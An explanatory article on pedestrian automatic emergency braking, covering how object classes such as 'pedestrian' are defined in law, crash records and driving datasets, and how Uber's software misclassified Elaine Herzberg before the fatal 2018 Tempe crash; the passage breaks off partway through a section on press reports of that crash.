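# Pedestrian collision avoidance systems and the definition of a pedestrian

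## What does a pedestrian braking system do, and where does the category "pedestrian" enter it?

A pedestrian collision avoidance system detects people on the road ahead of a motor vehicle and brakes when the vehicle is about to hit one of them. Most such systems are a type of automatic emergency braking (AEB) called pedestrian AEB. Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, 17 percent of that year's road deaths, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In that rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, required pedestrian AEB on new cars and light trucks.

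Automatic emergency braking (AEB) backs up the driver by giving a warning, braking if the driver does nothing, and adding force if the driver brakes too gently. It doesn't intervene for most of a journey, and the driver stays responsible throughout. Ford's *What is Pre-Collision Assist with Pedestrian Detection* says that the function can detect pedestrians, "but not in all conditions", and does not replace the driver's attention.

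An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task in place of a driver, as in a robotaxi or a self-driving test vehicle. It has to deal with every person near the road, including the many who are in no danger. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) describes two runs of such a test vehicle around a curve, using software that predicted a pedestrian's movement three seconds ahead. In one run, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk beside the lane, and the car drove past without braking. In the other, it predicted that the pedestrian would cross, and the car braked.

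AEB and ADS share much of their technology. In most designs of both, the response to an object depends on its class, which is the category the software assigns to it from a small fixed set, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Human drivers seldom need the category to decide how to respond. Someone who sees a figure in the road brakes, and works out afterwards whether the person was walking or cycling.

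### From sensor to brake

Suppose a man steps off the right-hand kerb and walks across a street while a car approaches at 40 km/h. A camera at the top of the windscreen records his shape and colours. A radar unit sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure his distance and how fast the gap is closing. The unit usually sits behind the front emblem or in the grille, according to Fundación MAPFRE's *AEB PEDESTRIAN*. Some cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points on his surface. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems have commonly relied on cameras, but the American motoring organisation AAA (2024) describes a more recent shift towards combining cameras with radar.

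Detection comes next, when software finds that something occupies a spot in the scene. Classification assigns that thing a class, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of camera software, does both in a single pass, drawing boxes around possible objects and giving each a score and a class.

Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, so that the software treats the man at 30 m and the man at 28 m as one object. It stores his positions as a tracking history and uses them to estimate his speed and direction. Path prediction uses that history to estimate where he will go next. If his predicted path meets the car's and little time remains, the computer applies the brakes.

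Manufacturers publish little about how their own versions of this chain work. An open example is SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB program. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail, including its thresholds. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. When the radar detects an object, the program computes how soon the car and the object will meet if both hold their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to a YOLO network, which has a single class, pedestrian, and returns yes or no. If the network returns yes, an anomaly detector rejects the image if it is too unlike the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full force, only if the resulting confidence clears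 a threshold.

The radar has already measured an object on a collision course before the network classifies the camera image. If the network does not classify the object as a pedestrian, the car continues without braking.

### How much time the chain has

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. Stopping distance has two parts: the ground that the car covers before its brakes act, and the ground that it covers while slowing down. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*:

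stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car at 40 km/h covers 11.1 m every second. If the brakes act after a delay of 0.3 s and then slow the car hard, at 9 m/s², it travels 3.3 m before they act and 6.9 m afterwards, about 10 m in all. At 40 km/h a car covers 10 m in 0.9 s, so the system must decide to brake at least 0.9 s before the predicted collision. An American consumer test, as NHTSA described it in 2023, leaves only slightly more room. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, the tester applies the brakes 12.2 m away, at a time to collision of 1.1 s, and the car passes only if it does not touch the vehicle.

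If the decision in the worked example comes just 0.3 s late, the car is still doing about 28 km/h when it reaches the man. Speed matters even more because it is squared in the second term, so at 80 km/h the same car needs 34 m to stop. The 0.3 s figure for the delay is not pessimistic, since the braking simulation in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) allows 200 ms for tracking and another 200 ms for the brakes.

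SMIRK's four-second window seems long compared with these numbers. At 40 km/h, it begins when the car is 44 m from the person and leaves about three seconds for the rest of the chain. The software has far less time if the person steps out from behind a parked van, or if the class it assigns to them changes from frame to frame.

The pedestrian also moves during those 0.9 s, covering 1.4 m at 1.5 m/s. If he is on course to meet the middle of a car 1.8 m wide, he is still half a metre outside its path at the last moment when braking can save him, so the car has to brake based on his predicted position.

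### Four places where the class matters

Developers first choose the list of classes, because the software can assign only those classes. It learns each class from examples. SMIRK's simulator offered eight human figures, including men and women in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Borg and colleagues trained the pedestrian network on three of the adults and kept the rest for testing. Their non-pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. None of the human figures uses a wheelchair or pushes anything. That is a reasonable simplification for a research demonstrator built for an empty country road, but a commercial developer must also decide, on a larger scale, whom to include and under which class name. Products differ even on common road users. According to Transport Canada's *How this technology works*, only "some more advanced systems" may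 also detect pedestrians, cyclists or large animals.

Each class can also bring its own assumptions about motion. Quintero, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*, built separate models for people who are walking, stopping, starting and standing, because one generic model normally predicts less accurately. Their method tracks the body's joints and picks the model that fits best. For someone about to stop, its mean error one second ahead was 24 cm. The method would probably not work unchanged for a person whose legs do not move, such as a wheelchair user or someone gliding on an e-scooter. Speed raises a similar problem. The 2019 occlusion simulation caps pedestrians at 2.0 m/s, so one can cover at most 1.8 m in 0.9 s. An e-scooter at 20 km/h covers 5 m in the same time, so if the software treats its rider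 as a walker, the rider may still be well to the side of the road when the car should be braking.

The software must also reach a set level of confidence before it brakes. In SMIRK, an object counts as a pedestrian only if the network gives it a score of 0.448 or higher. The developers chose that threshold to keep false positives to 0.1 percent of images, rather than deriving it from the harm of missing someone.

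The reason is false activation, which is braking when there is no real collision threat. A car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind, and after a few false activations a driver may switch the system off if the car allows it. Borg and colleagues compared needless braking with missing a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking as possibly fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. This comparison assumes an attentive driver. An ADS removes that driver, which greatly weakens the argument for tolerating a missed pedestrian, while needless braking remains as dangerous as before.

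False activations also happen on real roads. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reported that when NHTSA announced its AEB proposal in 2023, it was already investigating about 250,000 Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. That is a small number of complaints for so many trucks, though drivers surely do not report every event.

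How steep the exchange can be is visible in a braking system that Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built on a golf cart. It assigns no classes. Radar picks out a spot, and the camera merely checks whether that patch of the image contains enough edges to be an obstacle. On 317 hand-labelled patches, half of them without an obstacle, the team compared two thresholds:

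| Threshold | Obstacles missed (of 159) | Empty patches passed as obstacles (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, used on the cart | 1 | 80 |
| High | 29 | 24 |

At the low setting, the cart braked in all 33 staged sessions with a real threat and in all three staged without one. Three sessions on one vehicle are too few to estimate a rate of false braking, but they show why designers look for extra evidence before the system brakes. The most readily available evidence is a confident classification of the detected object.

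The same worry limits what regulators require. US federal regulations (eCFR) define AEB as covering imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". In its 2023 proposal, however, NHTSA called it unreasonable to require a response to every object, because many objects on roads are harmless. In one of NHTSA's consumer tests, a car drives towards a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over, and the car fails if it brakes hard.

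The class also matters in testing, because a test needs a figure to stand in for a person. Borg and colleagues wrote 38 basic scenarios for SMIRK. It had to brake in the 25 with a human figure and not brake in the 13 with a geometric shape. The choice of figures determines which people a pass is evidence for. Official tests use dummies of walking or standing adults and children, and in 2023 NHTSA left scooters, wheelchairs and walking aids to possible later research. A manufacturer that has to pass such a test has more reason to tune its software to those dummies than to anybody else.

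### People whose class is unclear

If the man in the example pushes a bicycle, he still moves at walking pace, but from the side the frame and wheels make up much of his outline. It is unclear whether he counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist, or two objects side by side. This question became notorious after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road.

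Other road users also fit the usual classes poorly. A wheelchair user sits low and moves on wheels. A pushchair hides the legs of the adult pushing it and puts a child a metre in front, where a camera may not recognise the child as a person. An e-scooter rider stands like a pedestrian but travels like a cyclist. A road worker may be kneeling, or may wear reflective strips that change how a body looks in headlights. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude a kneeling worker by design.

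*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews camera methods for protecting vulnerable road users, its term for people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists. It lists typical difficulties for each group but gives no rates. Those difficulties and the limits of the systems described above point to three separate failures.

The system may fail to detect a person. According to the review, one cause is the low profile of a wheelchair, and software often treats people with pushchairs, canes or luggage as background. The camera then supplies no object to the rest of the system, though radar or lidar may still do so. Better sensors and more training images of such people help.

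Software may also detect a person but assign the wrong class. The review mentions wheelchairs that resemble small vehicles or fixed obstacles, and scooter riders who are hard to tell from people on foot. The car may then predict the wrong path, or hold back because no class scores high enough. SMIRK's anomaly detector can cause a more serious error, because once it rejects an object, the object stays rejected whatever later images show. That policy was workable for Borg and colleagues in a simulation with one object at a time. On a street, the car would not brake for a woman whose pushchair had looked odd in a single distant image.

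The system may also assign the object to a class for which it does not brake. SMIRK must not respond to an animal or a traffic cone, even on a true collision course, because its developers assume that other functions in the car handle those. If a car's AEB covers only vehicles and pedestrians, labelling a man pushing a bicycle a "cyclist" can prevent braking. Labelling him a "pedestrian" can also prevent it if the car is travelling above the system's speed limit for pedestrians. Audi's *Pre sense Front with pedestrian recognition* gives the system's upper limit as 40 mph (64 km/h) for pedestrians and 127 mph (204 km/h) for vehicles. At 50 mph, a sharper camera would not help the man, because the braking rule excludes pedestrians at that speed.

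## Who counts as a pedestrian in law, in crash records and in training data?

A man pushing his bicycle across a street in Arizona is a pedestrian under state law, in the national record of fatal crashes, and generally under the labelling rules of the main public driving datasets. These sources agree much less about a woman crossing beside him in a wheelchair. She is a pedestrian under Arizona law, but the crash record puts her in a different category, one large dataset of street images groups her with motorcyclists, and another does not require detectors to find her.

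Legislators, crash analysts and dataset builders each defined "pedestrian" for a different purpose, so most of these differences are not mistakes. Only the dataset builders were thinking about software that has to recognise people.

### State law and the Vienna Convention

The Arizona Legislature's *28-101. Definitions* defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot". This applies whatever the person is carrying or pushing, so someone walking a bicycle is a pedestrian until they get on it. The wording is the same in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2132* (2019), which reprints the section with the 2018 amendments. Elaine Herzberg was therefore almost certainly a pedestrian in law when she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe in March 2018.

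The definition also includes some people who are not on foot. Users of manual and motorised wheelchairs are pedestrians, and so are users of self-balancing devices such as the Segway, which have one wheel or two wheels side by side and a top speed of no more than 15 mph (24 km/h). However, a manual wheelchair can qualify as a bicycle, because Arizona's definition of a bicycle includes racing wheelchairs and covers human-powered devices with three wheels on the ground, at least one of them more than 16 inches (41 cm) across. An athlete training in a three-wheeled racing chair is therefore not a pedestrian, but the user of an everyday wheelchair, which usually has four wheels, still is.

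The Arizona Legislature's current text has an entry for e-scooters that the 2019 reprint lacks. It defines an "electric standup scooter" as a device that weighs less than 75 pounds (34 kg), has handlebars and a floorboard, and goes no faster than 20 mph (32 km/h). The rider is not a pedestrian, because the rider is not afoot and the extension for wheelchairs and self-balancing devices does not cover e-scooters. Someone standing on an electric self-balancing device with side-by-side wheels does count as a pedestrian, even when moving at 20 km/h next to an e-scooter, whose wheels are in line.

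Vancouver Municipal Code's *7.16.020 Definitions* (2015), which applies in the city of Vancouver, Washington, uses the same words as the state's vehicle code. It defines a pedestrian as anyone who is afoot or who uses a wheelchair, a power wheelchair or a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. The classification of scooter riders therefore depends on the source of power, so someone on a kick scooter is a pedestrian and someone on an electric one is not. In Arizona, it is doubtful whether even a kick scooter rider is a pedestrian, because the entry for electric standup scooters covers those with "an electric motor or human power, or both". The Washington wording also seems to include a baby in a pushchair, which is a human-powered conveyance. Arizona's definition does not mention pushchairs, but the adult pushing one is afoot, and the law presumably has no need to classify the baby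 separately.

Most European traffic codes follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Its article on pedestrians also covers people pushing a cycle, but it recommends that they keep to the side of the road where traffic moves in their own direction, as it does for people pushing a moped, while other pedestrians who have to walk in the road should face oncoming traffic. National codes add details. France's treats people who wheel a cycle by hand or push a pram as pedestrians, along with disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace. Under that wording, someone in a powered wheelchair moving at 10 km/h is not a pedestrian.

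All these rules determine whose duties and rights of way a person has. Justia's *Persons in wheelchairs or on electric personal assistive mobility devices* (2005) reproduces an Arizona section that gives wheelchair users all the rights and duties of pedestrians, except under provisions that "by their nature can have no application". By the time of Counsel Stack's *Ariz. Rev. Stat. Ann. § 28-908* (2026), the legislature had added people who operate a "personal mobile cargo carrying device", a small powered carrier that follows its owner along the pavement. Legislators can extend pedestrian status to anyone who ought to be on the pavement or have priority on a crossing, even if that person looks little like someone on foot.

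A developer cannot copy the legal definition into a car's software, because it depends on facts that no sensor can observe from 40 m away, such as the weight of a scooter, its design speed or the diameter of a wheel. The definition also covers people who move very differently, from a walker to a Segway user at 24 km/h.

### Crash records

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is NHTSA's census of fatal crashes on American public roads. Analysts use the police report and other official documents to code each person in a crash as exactly one type. Anyone on foot is a pedestrian, including someone walking a bicycle. People riding bicycles have their own code. Wheelchair users, e-scooter riders, skateboarders and children in pushchairs are coded as people on "personal conveyances", which are devices that carry a person and have no pedals.

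A count based on the pedestrian code alone leaves out wheelchair users, although most of them would be pedestrians under Arizona and Washington law. If a manufacturer or regulator uses such a count to decide which crashes a braking system should prevent, the decision will not account for their deaths.

Coding by device keeps the categories from overlapping, so the same death is not counted twice. Analysts can also fill in the categories months later from a police officer's notes, because officers tend to note a wheelchair or a scooter. They seldom record how fast the person was moving or whether the person looked like a walker in the headlights.

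NHTSA chose a much wider category for its 2021 standing general order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order defines a vulnerable road user as any person who is not an occupant of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This includes everyone discussed so far, as well as motorcyclists. A company deciding whether to report a crash does not need to classify the person beyond establishing that they were not inside a car or truck. The breadth makes sense because an unnecessary report does little harm, whereas a missing one could leave a defect undetected. However, the term by itself does not distinguish a wheelchair user from a motorcyclist.

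The schemes differ even within one government department. The US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, used its own classes for the Intersection Safety Challenge it ran in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues list them in their review of camera methods. Pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, and riders of scooters and skateboards each have a class. A further class, "non-motorized device", covers people with canes, crutches, walkers, pushchairs, luggage, cardboard boxes or umbrellas, so a pedestrian who opens an umbrella changes class. This is sensible for a camera project, because an umbrella hides the head and shoulders by which software recognises a person, but it would be absurd in a statute. Zhang and colleagues add that these groups have no standard definition, which makes studies hard to compare.

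### What annotators do with each person

A driving dataset consists of recordings in which annotators have drawn a box or outline around each object by hand and chosen its class by following a written labelling rule. Developers then train research software on the labelled recordings.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) gives the most explicit rule. The dataset contains street images, 5,000 labelled finely and 20,000 coarsely, in which annotators assigned regions to one of 30 classes. Two of those classes are for humans. A "person" would "primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary", and a "rider" relies on a device. Under a fuller wording of the policy, the annotator imagines that the human moves one metre and stops again, and chooses "person" if the human would walk that metre.

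A man pushing a bicycle is labelled a person because he would move by walking. He keeps that label when he stands next to the bicycle with both legs on the same side of it. If he swings one leg over the frame, he is labelled a rider. The bicycle has its own label in both cases. To simplify the outlines, Cordts and colleagues had annotators treat background visible through a gap in an object as part of that object. If the man walks on the far side of his bicycle, the parts of his legs visible through the frame and wheels are therefore labelled "bicycle".

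Cityscapes labels wheelchair users as riders because they would use a device, rather than walk, to move one metre. The class also contains cyclists, motorcyclists, skateboarders, people on horses and Segways, and the drivers of road-cleaning machines and convertibles. The rule has the advantage of covering new devices without amendment. Shared e-scooters were not yet common in 2016, but their users count as riders because they rely on a device.

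Cordts and colleagues label babies as persons, although babies could hardly walk the metre that the definition requires. They label pushchairs as "dynamic", a leftover category for movable things such as rubbish bins, luggage and animals. They put that category under "void" and left it out of their benchmark. A baby whose face is visible could in principle be outlined as a person, but if a hood hides the baby, the labels show only an adult with a void patch in front.

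*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 1,000 scenes that the self-driving company nuTonomy recorded in the United States and Singapore, with three-dimensional boxes in 23 classes. Wheelchairs, pushchairs and "personal mobility" devices, such as scooters and Segways, each have a class whose full name begins with "human.pedestrian", as do the names for adults and children. For the detection task, on which research groups compare their software, Caesar and colleagues reduced the 23 classes to ten by merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices became "void", meaning that the task excludes them.

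Rarity explains only part of this. The class statistics for nuScenes give these numbers of boxes:

| nuScenes class | Annotated boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Pushchair | 1,072 | none |
| Wheelchair | 503 | none |
| Personal mobility | 395 | none |

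Police officers are rarer than pushchairs, but Caesar and colleagues kept them in the "pedestrian" class because they look like other adults on foot. They could have merged wheelchair users into the class too, instead of removing them from the benchmark altogether. That would have made the class slightly less uniform, since a seated figure on wheels has a different shape and moves differently, but with one wheelchair box for every 414 adult boxes, the effect would have been tiny.

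Older and simpler datasets give annotators less choice. KITTI, a German dataset from 2012 that shaped most later ones, scores detectors on cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It also has a label for people sitting down, but reporting one of them as a pedestrian doesn't affect a detector's score. Waymo's *Perception*, which describes the robotaxi company's public dataset, lists three-dimensional boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Wheelchair users and e-scooter riders have no class of their own, so annotators have to put them in one of these classes or leave them without a box. In a smaller part of the dataset, annotators labelled regions of the camera images using 28 classes, including "Pedestrian Object", apparently for things that people carry or push.

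The first Argoverse dataset, from the self-driving company Argo AI, separated people by what they were doing. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) defines a bicyclist as someone "actively riding a bicycle" and a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle. A man pushing his bicycle is therefore a pedestrian, but whether a wheelchair user is one depends on whether the annotator regards a wheelchair as a vehicle. A pushchair has its own class, defined as "a push-cart with wheels meant to hold a baby or toddler", which does not cover the child inside. Few of these distinctions affected the detectors, because the developers defined 15 classes but evaluated only three.

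Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) designed its successor, *Argoverse 2*, to fix this, noting that earlier datasets could not be used to evaluate the detection of pushchairs and wheelchairs. Their sensor dataset has 30 classes, including wheelchairs, pushchairs and riders of wheeled devices such as scooters, and they evaluate the 26 classes that have at least 6,000 boxes. No other dataset described here separates as many kinds of road user in its evaluation.

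Forty people could be enough to reach the threshold of 6,000 boxes. Each scene lasts 15 seconds and has ten labelled moments per second, so a person who stays in view throughout accounts for 150 boxes. The real number of people is probably higher, since people walk out of view, but the boxes certainly do not represent thousands of different wheelchair users. In nuScenes, scenes last 20 seconds and have two labelled moments per second, so its 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs.

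Wheelchair users again have no class of their own in the separate dataset that Argo AI released for path prediction. Wilson and colleagues use just five types of moving road user there: vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A developer who trains a detector on Argoverse 2 to recognise wheelchairs therefore has to decide, without further guidance, which of the five types to use when predicting a wheelchair's path.

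Researchers have also built datasets specifically of people with mobility aids. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) introduce one in *PMMA* because, they write, the main driving datasets do not distinguish between pedestrians with and without such aids.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows four people whose classification differs between sources. It omits an adult pushing a pushchair because nearly all the sources treat that adult as an ordinary pedestrian. "No own class" means that annotators had to choose among broader classes or leave the person out.

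| | Person walking a bicycle | Wheelchair user | Child in a pushchair | E-scooter rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona law | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, unless the chair qualifies as a bicycle | Not mentioned | Not a pedestrian |
| Washington law | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, by implication | Not a pedestrian |
| US fatality data (FARS) | Pedestrian | Personal conveyance | Personal conveyance | Personal conveyance |
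| NHTSA reporting order | Vulnerable road user | Vulnerable road user | Vulnerable road user | Vulnerable road user |
| Cityscapes | Person | Rider | Person if visible; buggy is void | Rider |
| nuScenes detection task | Pedestrian | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| KITTI and Waymo boxes | No own class | No own class | No own class | No own class |
| Argoverse 2 | Pedestrian, with a separate bicycle | Wheelchair | Pushchair | Rider of a wheeled device |

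A person walking a bicycle is the easiest case in the table to classify, because every rule that covers the case counts them as a pedestrian. If a car fails to recognise such a person as a pedestrian, its developers therefore cannot argue that the definition was unsettled.

Wheelchair users are the hardest case, because the law and the datasets classify them differently. Legislators count them as pedestrians on the grounds that they should be treated like people on foot. Cordts and colleagues classified people by how they move, so they left wheelchair users out of the "person" class. Each definition is reasonable for its purpose, but an engineer who reads "pedestrian" in a regulation and "person" in a dataset may easily assume that they refer to the same people.

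One solution is to label the relations between objects as well as their classes. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, covers such relations in its work on labelling, with a pedestrian and a bicycle as its example. An annotator could mark a person and a bicycle, and record that the person is pushing the bicycle. This takes more work per image, but each developer could decide later how to group them, and nobody would have to relabel the images if the definition of a pedestrian changed.

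### How a detector inherits the rule

During training, a network assigns each object or region in a labelled image a probability for each class. The training program compares these probabilities with the annotator's label and adjusts the network so that the labelled class will score higher next time. The network's only information about what a pedestrian is comes from these labels.

Suppose that a network looks at a wheelchair user and gives 0.6 to "person", 0.3 to "rider" and 0.1 to everything else. Under the Cityscapes rule the correct answer is "rider". The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

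loss = −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20

To reduce it, the program changes the raw score of each class in proportion to the target minus the probability. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, which gives:

- rider: 1 − 0.3 = +0.7
- person: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6
- everything else: 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

The network's first output, "person", would have been correct under Arizona law, but training moves the network away from it. The higher the probability it gave to "person" for the wheelchair user, the larger the correction. After enough examples, the network will classify wheelchair users as riders with high confidence, which is correct according to its training data.

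The harm this does depends on the rest of the car's software. The label does little harm if the car brakes for riders exactly as it does for persons, but if braking limits or path prediction differ by class, the car applies the rider's settings to the wheelchair user. Speeds can differ widely between the classes, and in nuScenes moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and moving bicycles 4 m/s, according to Caesar and colleagues.

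Broad classes can also be harder to learn. Cordts and colleagues compared networks by the overlap between the predicted region and the annotated one, where 100 percent is a perfect match. One of the best networks scored 78.9 percent for persons and 55.0 percent for riders. In a control experiment, they gave another network the correct outlines, so that it only had to classify what was inside, and it scored 90.6 and 69.2 percent. Most of the gap remained, which suggests confusion about the class. The labelling rule may not be the cause, though, since riders are less common than persons and the figures do not separate wheelchair users from the cyclists who probably make up most of the class.

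Deleting a class, as the nuScenes task did with wheelchairs, can do more harm than labeling it wrongly. The recording still shows the wheelchair user, but the list of correct answers has nothing at that spot. Unless the developer takes precautions, the training program treats the spot as background and lowers every score the network gave it, including the score for "pedestrian". In testing, a pedestrian detection there counts as a false alarm. Caesar and colleagues avoided a similar problem with bicycle racks, whose bicycles have no individual labels. They removed the laser points inside the racks before training their lidar detector, so that it would not learn to treat parked bicycles as background. A developer could do the same for wheelchairs, or restore them to the pedestrian class, since the original labels are still in the dataset.

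Pixels labelled "ignore", by contrast, need not affect training at all. Cordts and colleagues skipped these "void" pixels when they trained their own networks. A network trained this way learns nothing about buggies, including that they are not people, so its output for a buggy is extrapolated from other objects. That output may be fine, but the benchmark skips the same pixels, so a poor prediction does not lower the score and developers have no reason to notice it. KITTI's treatment of seated people has the same weakness.

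Even where the rule is clear, a detector may not be able to label a man and the bicycle he is pushing separately, because it has to find both. Caesar and colleagues tested a lidar detector on nuScenes and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. It scored 59.7 percent for pedestrians and 1.1 percent for bicycles, since a bicycle is thin and returns few laser points. A camera detector did better on bicycles, with 24.5 percent, and worse on pedestrians, with 37.0 percent. Both detectors date from 2019 and later ones are much better, but thin frames are physically difficult for any lidar to detect.

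Commercial systems may avoid some of these problems. Companies train mainly on their own recordings and seldom publish their classes or labelling rules, and Waymo's internal list of classes could well be longer than the four in its public dataset. Outsiders cannot check this from a product's description, because "pedestrian detection" in a car's manual could refer to any row of the table.

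## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a woman walking a bicycle?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Someone walking a bicycle is a pedestrian under Arizona law and most labelling rules, but the car's software never classified her as one. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not brake for her.

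The most complete account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. Uber gave NTSB investigators the car's recorded data. The investigators released their technical findings in the *Vehicle Automation Report* two weeks before the final report.

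Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own automated driving system (ADS) in the car, a Volvo XC90. The car had a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and it drove itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

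Herzberg walked from the wide central median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) further on, and signs told people to use it, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors.

The car detected Herzberg in good time, and the failure lay in what its software did next. Lidar and radar do not depend on street lighting, and the ADS reported no sensor fault during the trip. Visibility was also better than the video from the car suggests. Herzberg appears out of the dark in the video only two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour could see much further. A police officer who drove the same car towards the spot could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) away.

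### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed this timeline from the car's data. The radar made the first detection, and all the later classes come from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
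| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
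| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The car slowed slightly before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's system always predicted that Herzberg would either stand still or move along the next lane, parallel to the car, but she was walking across the road. She was 10 feet (3 m) from the median when the radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Judging by the lane widths, the car hit her about 40 feet (12 m) from the median, so she walked about 9 m at a brisk 1.6 m/s. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, she had already moved about 2 m sideways, and a straight line through her positions would have led into the car's lane.

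### How the software predicted her path

To predict an object's path, Uber's software first gave it a goal based on where objects of its class usually head. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths. The software gave both vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane. This is sensible for bicycles with riders, nearly all of which do follow it.

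The software assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other". It treated the object as stationary at its latest position and ignored it unless that position was directly in the car's path. The NTSB explains that the direction of an unknown object would also have been unknown. That is true of its typical direction, but the sensors can still measure which way it is moving.

Under the most damaging rule, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, and treated it as if it had just appeared. Speed and direction cannot be calculated from a single position, which is why "stationary" follows almost every change of class in the table. The rule may have been written because a sudden change of class can mean that the tracker has confused two objects, in which case the old positions belong to something else. The NTSB gives no reason for the rule,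 however, and Herzberg's successive positions lay along a plausible walking path.

When the software kept a classification only briefly, it had little movement history from which to predict a path. It had 0.3 seconds of history when it predicted, 3.9 seconds before impact, that the "vehicle" would follow the left lane, and 0.1 seconds when it predicted the same for the "bicycle" 2.5 seconds before impact. At 1.6 m/s, Herzberg moved about half a metre sideways in the first period and 16 cm in the second. Such small movements probably had little effect on the prediction compared with the goal of following the lane.

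The car's software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber's design relied on the software classifying an object consistently, which is hard when the object is a person with a bicycle. Herzberg held the bicycle on her left and the car came from her right, so her body was between the car and the bicycle's frame, with the wheels sticking out in front of her and behind. Neither NTSB report explains why the lidar software classified this shape as a vehicle rather than a person.

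### Could the software label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

Several press reports described a cruder flaw. According to an NTSB document quoted by McCausland (2019) of NBC News, the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". Fink (2019) reported a similar claim about detection in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, wrote more cautiously that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

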